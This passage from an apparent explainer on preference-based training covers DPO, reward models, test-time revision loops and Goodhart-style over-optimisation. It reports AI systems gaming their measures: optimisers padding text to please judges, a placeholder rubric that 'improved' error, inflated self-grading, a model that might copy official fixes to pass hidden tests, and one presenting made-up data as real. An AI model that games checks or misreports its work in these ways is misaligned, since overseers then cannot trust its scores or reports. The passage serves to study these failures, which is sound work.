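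DPO replaces π* with the policy it is training and fits that policy directly to the comparisons. At the start, the policy is identical to the reference policy, so it gives every human choice a probability of 50%. Each update makes the preferred answer more likely and the rejected one less likely. The update is larger when the policy's implied scores rank the rejected answer above the preferred one. When the researchers removed this weighting, the language model could degenerate.

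In experiments with models of up to 6 billion parameters, DPO did at least as well as PPO at controlling sentiment, summarising text and answering single questions. Thinking Machines' *Learning from Preferences*, a guide for users of the company's training service, describes DPO as simpler and cheaper, and a separate reward model with reinforcement learning as more flexible. One reason is that the reward model can score whatever the policy writes during training, while basic DPO learns only from pairs people have already compared.

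DPO does not prevent over-optimisation. If the judges liked the draft with the invented citation, DPO would make that draft more likely too. It also has the same problem as the Bradley–Terry model when judges are too consistent. If one answer wins every comparison with another, the DPO loss keeps falling as the losing answer's probability approaches zero, whatever the value of β.

### Training explanations that help people decide

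A reward model can predict what people will do instead of what they like. Shu, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Calibrating LLM Explanations to Human Decisions with Reinforcement Learning*, trained a language model to write hints that help readers tell whether a person or an AI wrote a social media post. The hints point out features to look for, such as informal language or neatly balanced phrases, without giving a verdict. The work, published in October 2026, had four stages:

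1. Volunteers on a public website read posts, along with hints from three commercial language models, and guessed who wrote each post. They made 21,263 guesses and were right 51.3% of the time.
2. The researchers used these guesses to train a simulator that predicts how likely a person is to guess "AI", given a post and a hint.
3. They trained Qwen 3.6, an open language model, with GRPO. It wrote eight hints for each post, and a hint earned more reward if the simulator predicted that more people would guess correctly. The objective included a KL penalty and a small charge for length.
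4. They tested the trained model's hints, several alternatives and no hints at all on 1,277 people, using 678 new posts.

People guessed correctly 63.8% of the time with the trained hints, 50.2% with no hints and 55.2% with the best of five other kinds of hint. In a second test, people guessed a US politician's party from a speech, and were right 61.7% of the time with trained hints and 51.2% with hints from a model that had only received instructions and examples.

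One of the five alternatives used ordinary RLHF, with a reward model fitted to 18,891 human preference comparisons between hints. People chose the resulting hints over the original ones 62% of the time, but guessed correctly with them only about 54% of the time. Another alternative trained the simulator on a language model's guesses instead of people's. That language model was right 76% of the time with the same hints that had left people near chance, so it was a poor guide to what people needed. Design studies in which a language model plays the expert warrant caution for the same reason.

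The simulator predicted that people would be right 71.2% of the time with the hints trained against it, but they were right only 63.7% of the time, before statistical adjustment. For three other trained models, its predictions matched the real figures or were too low. This pattern suggests some over-optimisation, though people's accuracy still improved.

The website did not offer all the kinds of hint at the same time, so some of the differences in this comparison could reflect who was visiting. Readers who only want to know who wrote a post would do better to ask the AI, because a version of Qwen 3.6 trained to classify the posts itself was right 85.6% of the time.

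### Where developers still use learned rewards

When a program can check an answer, developers have less need for a reward model. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a book on training language models, points out that a program that checks a maths answer or runs software tests gives the same result every time at almost no cost. A learned reward is an approximation, and training can lead the policy to exploit its flaws. But no program can check the answers to most open-ended requests.

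Written rubrics cover some of these cases. *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) describes how a rubric divides quality into explicit criteria. A language model judges each one, and a program combines the judgements into a score. The result depends heavily on how good the judge is.

Developers often combine all of these. *Step 3.5 Flash* (2026), a report on a language model from the Chinese company StepFun, divides the work like this:

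| Task | Source of reward |
|---|---|
| Code, logic and following instructions | Rule-based checker |
| Science and mathematics | Language model that checks the answer |
| Open-ended requests | Reward model trained on preferences |
| Research reports | Language model that applies a rubric |

The reward model for open-ended requests is a **generative reward model**, a language model that reasons about two answers before judging them. It compares each new answer with a fixed reference answer, and the reward is the estimated chance that the new answer is better. Answers with fabricated citations get a reward of zero, as the third draft in the example above would have.

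*Nemotron 3 Nano* cites several studies in which generative reward models worked better on new kinds of answers than traditional Bradley–Terry models. *Nemotron-Cascade 2* (2026) also uses a generative reward model, which compares every pair of answers the policy writes to a prompt. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) drops single-score reward models. On tasks that are hard to check, the language model judges its own answers using rubrics and a few human annotations, and training improves both its judging and its answers.

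*A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (2026) finds signs of similar criteria in the training of Kimi K2, GLM-5 and Qwen3, but notes that developers often document these practices only partly. Other developers use a ready-made reward model. *Rufus-Air* (2026) describes a final training stage in which a publicly available reward model scored the policy's answers to 75,815 prompts, with no new human labels.

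Automatic checkers have flaws too. For *Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026), NVIDIA trained a model to fix software and rewarded it for passing hidden tests. NVIDIA had to delete later versions of the code and block downloads from GitHub so that the model couldn't copy the official fix. For chat, it used RLHF with a generative reward model and found that larger, more capable policies exploited the reward model's weaknesses more often, particularly when the reward model was smaller or less capable than the policy. NVIDIA then built a new reward model from Nemotron 3 Ultra itself and trained it on more data.

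## How can a language model revise a draft using a preference model?

A reward model can also guide the rewriting of a single answer. A score alone doesn't show what to change, because a low number could mean that a draft is too short, factually wrong or rude. In *Test-Time Preference Optimization*, Li, Hu and colleagues (2025) addressed this by having the language model explain in words why one draft scored higher than another. Their method, **test-time preference optimisation** (TPO), runs while the model is answering a prompt and leaves its weights unchanged.

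### From scores to instructions

In one of their examples, a user asks which universities are best for studying robotics. The method goes through these steps:

1. **Sample.** The language model writes several drafts, normally five.
2. **Score.** A separate reward model scores each draft. In the example, the lowest score is −6.5 and the highest is −0.3.
3. **Explain.** The language model reads the best and worst drafts and writes a critique of both. Here, the best draft lists five universities and the worst names only one.
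4. **Instruct.** The model turns its critique into suggestions, such as adding job placement rates and industry partnerships.
5. **Rewrite.** It follows the suggestions to write five new drafts.
6. **Repeat.** The reward model scores the new drafts, which join the old ones in a pool. The best and worst drafts in the whole pool supply the next critique. After a set number of rounds, the program returns the highest-scoring draft in the pool.

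The explanation in step 3 is a guess, because the reward model supplies only numbers. If the best draft won because it was the longest, the language model may still attribute its success to useful detail. The reward model is also the loop's only check on added facts, such as job placement rates.

Keeping a pool matters because a revision can be worse than the draft it replaces. *Refine-n-Judge* (2025) describes a loop that always kept the latest revision. Its answers grew wordier, and the ninth version beat the sixth only 40% of the time. Specific instructions matter too. In 12-turn conversations about ideas, code and mathematics, Javaji, Gauri and Zhu (*Another Turn, Better Output?*, 2025) found that after the first few turns, vague requests to "improve it" often brought no further progress or turned correct answers into wrong ones, while targeted requests reliably changed the quality they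 named.

Li and colleagues also tested a version in which the language model revised the best draft without seeing the worst one. The preference model's scores still rose, but from the second round onwards they rose more when the language model saw both drafts. For language models already trained on preferences, revising without seeing the worst draft added little.

### Two rounds of revision compared with DPO

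Li and colleagues started with a 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 model trained on example answers but not on preferences. They improved it in two ways, using the same reward model for both. For DPO, which trains a model directly on comparisons, they used the reward model to pick the best and worst of five answers to each of about 64,000 prompts, then trained the language model on those pairs. For TPO, they left the language model unchanged and ran two rounds of revision on each test prompt.

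| Test | Who or what judges | Starting model | DPO | TPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | The reward model used in the loop | −4.1 | −2.8 | −0.6 |
| AlpacaEval 2, raw win rate | Another language model | 16.8% | 23.1% | 40.5% |
| AlpacaEval 2, adjusted for length | Another language model | 27.8% | 32.3% | 33.0% |
| Arena-Hard | Another language model | 44.1% | 50.4% | 69.7% |
| XSTest (refusing only unsafe requests) | A classifier | 87.8% | 89.8% | 90.4% |
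| MATH-500 | Known answers | 61.8% | 63.4% | 71.2% |

The first row gives the learned scores that TPO uses to pick answers, so the rise shows that the search worked but is weak evidence of true quality. The other rows are separate evaluations, though none used human raters.

Length seems to explain much of TPO's lead on AlpacaEval. Language models that compare answers tend to favour longer ones, and TPO's lead over DPO falls from 17 percentage points in the unadjusted row to less than one in the length-adjusted row. The mathematics result is stronger evidence for TPO, because a longer answer is no more likely to match the known solution. But TPO chose from 15 drafts per problem, while the DPO model wrote one answer, so some of that gain could come from selection alone.

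Two rounds also helped models that had already been trained on preferences. Mistral-Small, with 22 billion parameters, went from 45.7% to 53.4% on the length-adjusted AlpacaEval measure and from 57.6% to 62.2% on MATH-500.

A larger search, with five rounds of 20 drafts, had uneven effects. The starting model's raw AlpacaEval win rate rose from 40.5% to 55.7%, and its length-adjusted rate from 33.0% to 37.8%. Its learned score rose by another point. But correct answers on MATH-500 rose only from 71.2% to 71.8%, and the XSTest result fell from 90.4% to 89.6%.

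### More drafts or more rounds

The program can use extra computing to write more drafts per round or to run more rounds. On the HH-RLHF prompts, the learned score rose and then levelled off as the number of drafts per round went from 5 to 20. Four rounds of 5 drafts scored about as well as two rounds of 15, with 25 drafts in total instead of 45, counting the first batch. More rounds take longer, though, because the program can write all the drafts in a round at once but has to run the rounds in sequence.

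With no rounds of revision, TPO is best-of-*n* sampling. Li and colleagues had GPT-4 compare the two methods on a random sample of prompts. It preferred TPO's answer, chosen from 15 drafts, to the best of 30 drafts 65.2% of the time and to the best of 60 drafts 57.5% of the time. Revision therefore seems to produce answers that the model would rarely write without it, although GPT-4 may share the usual bias towards longer answers.

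Li and colleagues estimate that TPO needs 9.3 quadrillion calculations per prompt, compared with 72,840 quadrillion to train the DPO model. At that rate, revising responses to about 7,800 prompts would take as much computation as the training.

With Llama 3.1 8B, a much smaller model, the learned scores of the drafts fell from round to round. Li and colleagues conclude that the method needs a model that can interpret its own critiques and act on them, and suggest that training small models for these steps might help.

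### Merging several drafts

TPO builds each critique from two drafts, so it can miss a good point in the second-best one. *Textual Self-Attention Network* (Mo, Ruan and colleagues, 2026) describes a variant, TSAN, that merges several drafts. The reward model picks the top four, and the language model analyses the strengths and weaknesses of each. In a further call, it uses this analysis to combine them into a new answer. It then critiques the merged answer and writes four improved versions, which become candidates for the next top four.

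Mo and colleagues compared the two methods over five rounds, using gpt-oss 20B, an open-weight model from OpenAI, and a compressed version of the same Llama model.

| Test | Llama 70B | With TPO | With TSAN | gpt-oss 20B | With TPO | With TSAN |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlpacaEval 2, raw | 4.9% | 22.2% | 17.1% | 70.3% | 72.7% | 75.9% |
| AlpacaEval 2, adjusted | 3.0% | 18.3% | 18.6% | 61.6% | 63.9% | 67.9% |
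| Arena-Hard 2 | 5.5% | 6.0% | 8.5% | 72.5% | 75.2% | 82.8% |
| MATH-500 | 22.0% | 32.0% | 28.2% | 96.0% | 95.0% | 97.6% |

Merging was clearly better on gpt-oss, but the results on Llama were mixed. TSAN also raised learned scores on Llama 3.1 8B, the model that TPO made worse. Mo and colleagues suggest that comparing concrete drafts is easier for a small model than acting on an abstract critique. TSAN uses about a quarter more computation per prompt than TPO.

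On Qwen-3-Plus, a commercial model, TSAN raised the raw AlpacaEval win rate from 68.4% to 71.7%, but the length-adjusted rate fell from 65.1% to 57.6%. The learned score on HH-RLHF also fell, which is surprising because TSAN selects its final answer by learned score.

### College essays and a generous judge

In many revision loops, a language model with a written rubric gives both the scores and the critique, in place of a separate reward model. In *Spontaneous Reward Hacking in Iterative Self-Refinement*, Pan, He and colleagues (2024) were the first to clearly measure how such a loop can fail. They had people grade the essays the model had judged, using the same rubric.

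One experiment started with 23 college application essays written by people. The same model, either GPT-3.5 or GPT-4, played both judge and author under different instructions. The judge scored each essay from 1 to 10 for grammar and punctuation, depth, detail, style and overall quality, and suggested improvements. The author then rewrote the essay, and the cycle ran five times.

The researchers also varied whether the judge and the author each saw one or three earlier rounds, which gave four settings and 92 series of essays per model. They hired 23 people with a background in the humanities to grade the essays. Three people graded each essay, and no grader saw two versions of the same essay.

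With GPT-3.5, the judge and the human graders gave the original essays similar scores. The judge's scores then rose well above the human scores and stayed high, while the human scores fell in the last round. Grammar and punctuation was the only rubric item on which both scores kept rising. On the other items, human scores levelled off after one revision or declined towards the end.

A second GPT-3.5 judge, which saw each essay alone and had no influence on the revisions, gave scores that stayed close to the human graders'. So using a language model as a judge does not by itself explain the inflated scores. The experiment did not test a judge that saw each essay alone but also steered the revisions, though such a judge would still give the author a target to optimise for.

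The problem was worse when the author and judge were given the same number of earlier rounds. The judge's scores then diverged clearly from the human ones, and the gap was wider with three shared rounds than with one. When one role was given more rounds than the other, the gap was not statistically significant. Pan and colleagues suggest that a shared history leads both roles to misread the rubric in the same way, but they did not test different models as author and judge.

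GPT-4 showed less of the effect. Its scores were still too generous, but human ratings rose in the later rounds instead of falling.

### When the draft is a set of instructions

A program can also revise the prompt that tells a language model how to do a job. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (Wahi, 2026) describes several months of doing this for contract review, legal compliance and code quality. In each round, one language model rewrote the prompt, another scored the resulting work, and the program kept the change if it raised the score.

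In one optimisation loop, a judge checked whether an agent's reasons for flagging a contract clause matched a human reviewer's. The optimiser rewrote the agent's prompt so that every explanation began with a standard passage full of words the judge favoured. The pass rate rose from 23.1% to 80.0%, but the agent was no more precise at finding faulty clauses.

A shortcut of this kind does more damage in a prompt than in a draft. Wahi (2026) points out in *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* that a misleading instruction in a shared prompt can affect a whole class of later answers, whereas a misleading explanation in one revision loop may affect one. But people can at least read the prompt and restore an earlier version.

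In another loop, the optimiser rewrote the judge's instructions to bring its ratings of code closer to reference scores on a five-point scale. In an early version, the optimiser replaced the whole rubric with a placeholder. The judge's replies then contained no ratings, and the software silently filled in a 3 every time. The average error fell from 0.96 to 0.92 because the original judge had given too many 4s and 5s. The program therefore chose the placeholder rubric, and a human audit caught the mistake.

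A later judge matched the reference scores exactly on 80% of the 15 code directories used to tune it, but on only 51.9% of all 54. If that figure includes the 12 matches from the tuning set, the judge matched 16 of the other 39, or 41%. Senior engineers had scored only the original 15, and a language model calibrated against their scores had labelled the rest. The drop may therefore partly reflect that model's errors, and it does not directly measure agreement with people.

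Wahi's best fix was to make the judge give its reasons before its score, which raised agreement on the full set from 42.6% to 51.9%, or five more directories, in a single run. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility*, found that the opposite order was better for training. In 12 of 16 comparisons, policies did best with a judge that gave its verdict first, and the advantage was clearest for a small judge. Neither order looks like a safe default for every judge.

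### Revision with current models

Zhang and colleagues also tested a single round of revision on medical and scientific questions. A judge read the draft and a rubric, chose up to three kinds of improvement from a list of eight, and then wrote advice without looking at the rubric again. A separate language model scored the revised answers higher in all eight settings, by 1.1 to 22.8 points. But the judge had seen the rubric before choosing what to improve, so the advice could point the writer towards whatever the rubric rewarded.

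*Iterated creation, grading, and revision of data science projects by language models* (Alexander, 2026) tested seven current models on a longer task. Each had to find a dataset, analyse it and write a short paper. A grader marked the work against 26 criteria, and the writer revised it twice. Every model worked with every grader, including itself, in three separate runs.

The average mark rose from 59% to 76%. The first revision added 13 points and the second added 5. When a grader marked the same final project three times, its marks differed by almost 4 points on average. About half of the changes in the last round were smaller than that, so they meant little.

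Alexander also let the writers revise without feedback, or gave them all the time and tool use in one long session. The marks below come from the six models other than the writer.

| Writer | Revised with feedback | Revised without feedback | One long session |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 94% | 93% | 95% |
| GPT-6 Sol | 93% | 92% | 90% |
| GPT-6 Luna | 87% | 78% | 85% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 45% | 8% | 0% |

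The feedback itself added almost nothing for the two strongest writers. It mattered most for Haiku 4.5, which often presented made-up data as real. This fault earned a mark of zero, and the graders pointed it out in their comments. A study may therefore overstate the judge's contribution if it reports gains from a revision loop without giving the same model equal time to work alone.

Models marked their own final projects about 9 points higher on average than other graders did, but the difference ranged from 37 points higher for Haiku 4.5 to 7 points lower for Opus 5.5. Models that favoured their own work also tended to mark everyone generously. Shared history cannot explain the gap, because the grader saw only the current files and the results of running them.

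Revision sometimes made projects worse. In 26 of 294 revisions, a project that had worked stopped working, nearly always because the writer ran out of time or tool calls. In one case, Haiku 4.5 gave a project by Gemini 3.8 Flash a mark of 99% and made one comment. Gemini damaged the paper's formatting while trying to act on the comment, and the mark fell to 89%.

High marks were also a poor guide to correctness. Alexander added seven faults, one at a time, to a project that had scored well. Only one of them, replacing the real data with simulated data, lowered the marks substantially. No people graded the revised projects, so the study cannot show how much of the 17-point gain a human reader would notice.

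### Revisions rated by people

In *Pairing Expert Critique with LLM-Driven Refinement* (Ling, Admassu and Rosenthal, 2026), finance professionals compared three answers to each question about a company, chose the best and commented on it. A language model then revised the winning answer in two ways, one using the experts' comments and the other using only their votes. With only the votes, the model had to infer why the winning answer was better, much as in TPO.

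Another 100 professionals rated the original and both revisions without knowing which was which. On a ten-point scale, the originals averaged 6.87, the revisions based on comments 7.33 and those based on votes 7.29. Both gains were statistically significant, but the difference between the two methods was not. Votes showing which answer had won were nearly as useful to the model as comments explaining why. The comments did not always help it cut irrelevant material. In one case, the version based on votes reduced a rambling answer from 1,643 words to 478, while the version based on comments kept most of the digression.

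A language model's scores can also be close to human ratings after revision. In *LLM Review* (2026), language-model agents reviewed one another's creative writing, and the language-model judge's average scores differed from human ratings by at most 0.018 on a scale from 0 to 5. Scores for two of the five qualities rose slightly until the fourth round and then declined.

Revision is more likely to worsen a strong draft than a weak one. In the finance study, the weakest answers improved by up to 4 points, while those originally rated 9 or 10 fell by 2.2 points on average. Some of that fall is probably regression to the mean, since answers with unusually high average ratings often happened to get generous raters. But Ling and colleagues also found that revision had restructured good answers unnecessarily and made them less specific. They recommend revising only answers whose estimated quality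 is below a set threshold.

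## Why can true quality fall while the learned score rises?

Regression to the mean probably explains part of the fall in the best finance answers' ratings. It also affects any solution that an optimiser picks for its high learned score. The score may be high because the solution is good or because the preference model overrates it, and selecting for high scores favours both good solutions and overrated ones.

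### Selecting on noise

Suppose the learned score is the true quality plus an independent error. Measure both from their averages, and let each have a normal distribution with a variance of 1. About one solution in 430 then scores 4 or more. The expected quality of a solution that scores exactly 4 follows in three steps:

1. Quality and error have the same distribution, and the score reveals only their sum. Their expected values must therefore be equal.
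2. The two expected values add up to 4.
3. Each is therefore 2.

If the variances of quality and error differ, the expected quality is the score multiplied by quality's share of the total variance. With a quality variance of 1 and an error variance of 3, a score of 4 gives an expected quality of only 1. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (Khalaf, Verdun and colleagues, 2025) compares this to the winner's curse in auctions, where the highest bidder has usually overestimated what the item is worth.

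This explains why a chosen solution tends to be worse than its score, but not why true quality falls as the score rises. With equal variances, a solution that scores 6 has an expected quality of 3, which is still better than the 2 expected from a solution that scores 4. The highest-scoring solution therefore remains the best choice, and further optimisation keeps helping. Gao and colleagues point out that if this kind of noise were the only problem, true quality could never fall as the learned score rose. A decline requires errors that are occasionally very large, or solutions unlike the ones people compared.

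### Rare, large errors

An earlier example involved a trick that appears in one answer in a thousand. Suppose it adds 10 points to an answer's learned score without changing its quality, and that every other answer's score is exactly right. This reward model looks excellent because its scores have a correlation of 0.95 with true quality, compared with 0.71 for the model with normal errors. The table shows the results of best-of-*n* sampling with each model.

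| Answers sampled | Learned score, rare trick | True quality, rare trick | True quality, normal errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.6 | 1.5 | 1.1 |
| 100 | 3.2 | 2.3 | 1.8 |
| 1,000 | 7.7 | 1.4 | 2.3 |
| 3,000 | 10.4 | 0.9 | 2.5 |
| 100,000 | 12.5 | 2.5 | 3.1 |

With 100 samples, the more accurate model picks better answers. With 1,000, it picks worse ones, because the samples usually include an answer that uses the trick, and that answer always scores highest. With 100,000, about a hundred answers use the trick, and best-of-*n* picks the best of them, so quality recovers.

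Khalaf and colleagues describe four patterns: steady improvement, a rise followed by a fall, a fall followed by a rise, and immediate decline. They conclude from a theorem that true quality under best-of-*n* changes direction at most once. The rare trick is a counterexample because quality changes direction twice, even when it is capped and shifted to fit the theorem's conditions. Quality does have a single peak if the average quality of answers with a given learned score rises and then falls as that score increases. Without such a condition, a developer who sees quality recovering cannot assume that it won't fall again.

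True quality may never recover if there are ever rarer tricks that earn ever larger scores. An error is heavy-tailed if the chance of it exceeding a given size shrinks more slowly than any exponential as that size grows. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) studies errors that are independent of true quality. It proves that if the errors are light-tailed and quality has no upper limit, weakening the KL penalty lets true quality rise without limit. If the errors have heavy enough tails, selecting answers with higher and higher scores eventually brings average quality back to where it started. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (El-Mhamdi and Hoang, 2024) separates cases where too much optimisation is merely useless from cases where it does harm, and proves that which case occurs depends on the tail of the error.

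Heavy-tailed scores also make the KL penalty ineffective. Suppose a fraction 1/*t*² of the reference policy's answers score above *t*, so that one in a million scores above 1,000. A policy that gives such answers 1% of the time raises its average score by about 10 points or more, but its KL divergence from the reference policy is less than 0.1 nats. It could gain as much with a divergence of less than 0.0002 nats by giving answers that score above a million once in 100,000 times. In both cases nearly all its answers are unchanged, so true quality hardly changes and the penalty is tiny.

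Kwa and colleagues looked for heavy tails in two reward models and mostly found light ones. One of them, Starling 7B, gave close to normally distributed scores to 16,000 texts written by a chat model, although its scores for random strings were harder to classify. A search for high-scoring strings found only text so improbable that using the best of it 1% of the time would increase the KL divergence by 13 nats and the average score by about 0.02 points. This is reassuring about these two fairly small models, but the guarantee for light tails also needs the error to be independent of true quality, which Kwa and colleagues think is unlikely in practice. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (2025) develops definitions that don't need this assumption.

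### Goodhart's law and its four kinds

Economists met the problem long before anyone trained a reward model. In 1975, Charles Goodhart observed that a statistical pattern tends to collapse once policymakers try to use it for control. The popular version is "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, distinguish four ways this can happen:

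- **Regressional.** Selecting on an imperfect measure also selects on its noise. *Embedded Agency* (2019) gives the example of drafting basketball players on height alone.
- **Extremal.** A relationship that holds for ordinary cases breaks down in extreme ones. For example, an instrument that reads too low in winds beyond its design limit becomes a poor guide to wind damage.
- **Causal.** Changing the measure does not change the goal. A teacher who alters pupils' marks has not taught them anything.
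- **Adversarial.** Someone with different aims exploits the measure. In a story from colonial India, the British paid a reward for dead cobras, so people bred cobras to kill.

One flaw in a reward model can involve several of these failures. Gao and colleagues use answer length as an example. Suppose judges prefer longer answers because those contain more information, and the reward model learns to reward length. Padding an answer then raises its score without adding information, which is a causal failure. Or suppose extra length does help, but only up to the length of the longest answers the judges saw. The model will keep rewarding length beyond that point, which is an extremal failure.

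Regressional error is the easiest to handle, at least in principle, because anyone who knows the two variances can read a score of 4 as an expected quality of 2. *Embedded Agency* compares the difference between regressional and extremal failures to the difference between interpolation and extrapolation, and notes that extremal failures are harder to anticipate because behaviour can change sharply.

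### Distribution shift

Extremal failures are a form of **distribution shift**, in which the optimiser moves towards solutions unlike those the preference model learned from. Suppose the engineer has compared cars weighing between 1,400 and 1,600 kg and always preferred the lighter of two otherwise similar designs. A weighted sum will score an 1,100 kg car even higher because it is lighter, so the optimiser will propose it, although she never compared cars that light.

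A low average error before optimisation does not rule out large errors afterwards. Suppose a reward model's mean squared error on the reference policy's answers is 0.01, which is a root-mean-square error of 0.1. All of that error could come from one answer that the reference policy gives once in a thousand times. The score of that answer would then be wrong by √(0.01 × 1,000), or about 3.2 points. If training made the policy always give that answer, the root-mean-square error would rise from 0.1 to about 3.2, although the reward model had not changed.

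Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, turn this into a limit on every method that selects from a reference policy's answers. Their measure of coverage, *C*, is how many times likelier a better policy makes its own answers than the reference policy does, averaged over those answers. They prove that for any selection method there are cases in which it falls short of the better policy by at least

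¼ √(*C* × mean squared error)

With *C* = 1,000 and the same error of 0.01, the shortfall is 0.8 points. More sampling cannot remove it, because the information needed to tell good answers from overrated ones is missing.

Best-of-*n* provably gets worse once *n* is too large. Tests on school mathematics problems, where accuracy is easy to check, showed this effect. As the number of samples grew, the learned score kept rising, while the share of correct answers rose at first and then fell.

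### Measuring the rise and fall

Gao and colleagues were the first to measure this pattern carefully, using a gold reward model with 6 billion parameters. They used it to label 100,000 pairs of answers, marking the higher-scoring answer in each pair as preferred, and held back a tenth of the labels for testing. They trained reward models with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters on the rest, then optimised language models against these smaller models and tracked the gold score.

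Let *d* be the square root of the KL divergence from the reference policy. The gain in gold score followed one curve for best-of-*n* and another for reinforcement learning:

best-of-*n*: gain = *d*(α − β*d*)

reinforcement learning: gain = *d*(α − β ln *d*)

The coefficient α sets how fast quality improves at first, and β sets how strongly further optimisation counteracts that improvement. Their values differ between the two methods. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-*n* curve using data for up to 1,000 samples, and it correctly predicted results for up to 60,000. The curve for reinforcement learning is probably inaccurate very close to the start, where its slope would be infinite.

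Each curve peaks where its slope is zero:

- **Best-of-*n*.** The slope is α − 2β*d*, so the peak is at *d* = α/(2β) and the gain there is α²/(4β). The gain returns to zero at *d* = α/β. This is twice the distance, so the KL divergence is four times as large as at the peak.
- **Reinforcement learning.** The slope is α − β − β ln *d*, so the peak is at *d* = e^(α/β − 1) and the gain there is β*d*. The gain returns to zero when *d* is e times as large, which makes the KL divergence about 7.4 times as large.

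With made-up values of α = 1 and β = 0.2, best-of-*n* peaks at 6.25 nats, or about 1,400 samples, with a gain of 1.25. Losing the whole gain would take 25 nats, or roughly 200 billion samples, so in practice best-of-*n* would never fall below its starting point on this curve. Reinforcement learning with α = 1 and β = 0.4 peaks at 20 nats and loses its whole gain by 148 nats. Training can reach that distance because it keeps moving the policy for as long as it runs.

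Gao and colleagues attribute the gap between the learned and gold scores during the gold score's initial rise to regressional error, and the gold score's later decline mostly to extremal error. This explanation fits the shapes of the curves, but they did not test it, for example by inspecting the answers that lost quality. The essays described earlier followed a similar path when GPT-3.5 judged its own revisions, though in that case people gave the grades.

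### What moves the peak

Larger reward models delayed the decline in true quality. In Gao and colleagues' reinforcement learning experiments, the same α worked for every size of reward model, while β fell steadily as the models grew. The peak's location depends on β through an exponent, so a small reduction in β moves the peak a long way. In the made-up example, lowering β from 0.4 to 0.35 moves it from 20 nats to 41.

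More comparisons also helped, but with fewer than about 2,000, reward models of every size did little better than chance. Quadrupling the amount of data made a substantial difference, while training on the same data four times had no effect.

Policy size had little effect on overoptimisation. A policy with 6 billion parameters started out better than one with 1.2 billion and gained less from optimisation, but both peaked at nearly the same KL divergence and had almost the same gap between learned and gold scores. This evidence is limited because only two sizes were tested, and both policies were too weak to manipulate a reward model deliberately. Gao and colleagues warned that their curves might not hold for more capable policies. NVIDIA's later trouble with its larger policies suggests that size can matter more than it did here.

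The gold score at any given KL divergence was the same with or without a KL penalty, so the penalty's effect was like stopping training early. The penalty did raise the learned score at a given divergence, which widened the gap between the learned and gold scores. Gao and colleagues caution that this result may depend on their training settings.

KL divergence is a good measure of progress within one method but a poor way to compare methods, because the same divergence does not represent the same amount of optimisation in each. Best-of-*n* searches close to the reference policy, and its divergence grows only with the logarithm of *n*. In reinforcement learning, each update builds on the last, and the divergence grew roughly with the square of the number of steps. Learning to write "however" instead of "but" would increase a policy's divergence without changing either score, while a small,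 well-aimed change can greatly affect quality. When Gao and colleagues plotted the gold score against the learned score rather than against divergence, the two methods looked much more alike, although reinforcement learning reached a higher peak gold score.

All these results measure how far a reward model departs from its labels. If the labels misrepresent what people want, the gold score will not show it.

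### How much optimisation the data can support

Gao and colleagues found no simple rule for how the peak depends on the number of comparisons. In September 2026, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, proposed one. In their model, there is a large pool of possible answers, and the true quality of each is an independent draw from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. A prompt makes each answer relevant with probability *p*. If *p* is high, comparisons collected for one prompt are often useful for another, so *p* is a rough stand-in for how well preference data generalises. With *M* comparisons and a budget of *K* nats of drift, the average gain in true quality is at most

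σ √(2 min{*K*, ln(1 + 2*pM*)})

The two quantities inside the minimum come from separate arguments.

A policy that ignores quality produces answers of average quality. A general inequality about KL divergence implies that a policy within *K* nats of it can raise average quality by at most *K*/*t* + *t*σ²/2, for any positive *t*. This limit is tightest at *t* = √(2*K*)/σ, where it equals σ√(2*K*). It grows in proportion to *d* = √*K*, as the best-of-*n* curve measured by Gao and colleagues does at first.

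The comparison data limit the expected quality of the chosen answer. *M* comparisons involve at most 2*M* different answers, of which about 2*pM* are relevant to a new prompt. The data give no information about any other answer, so its expected quality is the average. Even someone who knew the exact quality of every compared answer could do no better than choose the best relevant one. The expected maximum of *N* normal draws is at most σ√(2 ln *N*) above average, and the extra 1 in the formula allows for falling back on an average answer.

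The table shows the result for σ = 1 and *p* = 0.01, which are again made-up values.

| Comparisons | Drift beyond which the limit stops rising | Largest possible gain |
|---|---|---|
| 3,000 | 4.1 nats | 2.9 |
| 30,000 | 6.4 nats | 3.6 |
| 300,000 | 8.7 nats | 4.2 |
| 3,000,000 | 11.0 nats | 4.7 |

Ten times as much data supports only about 2.3 more nats of drift, and each tenfold increase adds less to the possible gain than the last. Aouad and colleagues advise setting the drift budget close to ln(*pM*), because a smaller budget leaves information in the comparisons unused and a larger one risks over-optimisation. Drift in best-of-*n* grows with ln *n*, so following this advice means increasing the number of samples in proportion to the number of comparisons.

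In practice, nobody knows *p*, so the rule shows how the stopping point should move as data accumulate but not where it is. The formula also gives a ceiling that levels off rather than falling. If a reward model made perfect use of the comparisons, true quality would plateau. It declines because reward models are more confident than their data justify.

Aouad and colleagues also show that the limit is nearly attainable. With √(2*M*) answers, there are enough comparisons to cover every pair and reveal the complete ranking. When *K* and *M* are large, picking from the top of this ranking achieves at least about 71% of the maximum gain. Noisy answers don't change the limit, but getting close to it then takes more data.

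They tested the rule with a gold reward model of 70 billion parameters and reward models of 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion. The largest dataset had 300,000 comparisons, 300 for each of 1,000 prompts, and the smallest had 600. For each trained reward model, they sampled up to 8,192 answers to each of 128 new prompts and recorded the highest average gold score that best-of-*n* reached. Then they used R², which is 1 for a perfect fit, to check which function of *M* best matched the smallest model's peaks.

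| Function of *M* | R² |
|---|---|
| √ln *M* | 0.992 |
| ln *M* | 0.990 |
| √*M* | 0.803 |
| *M* | 0.571 |

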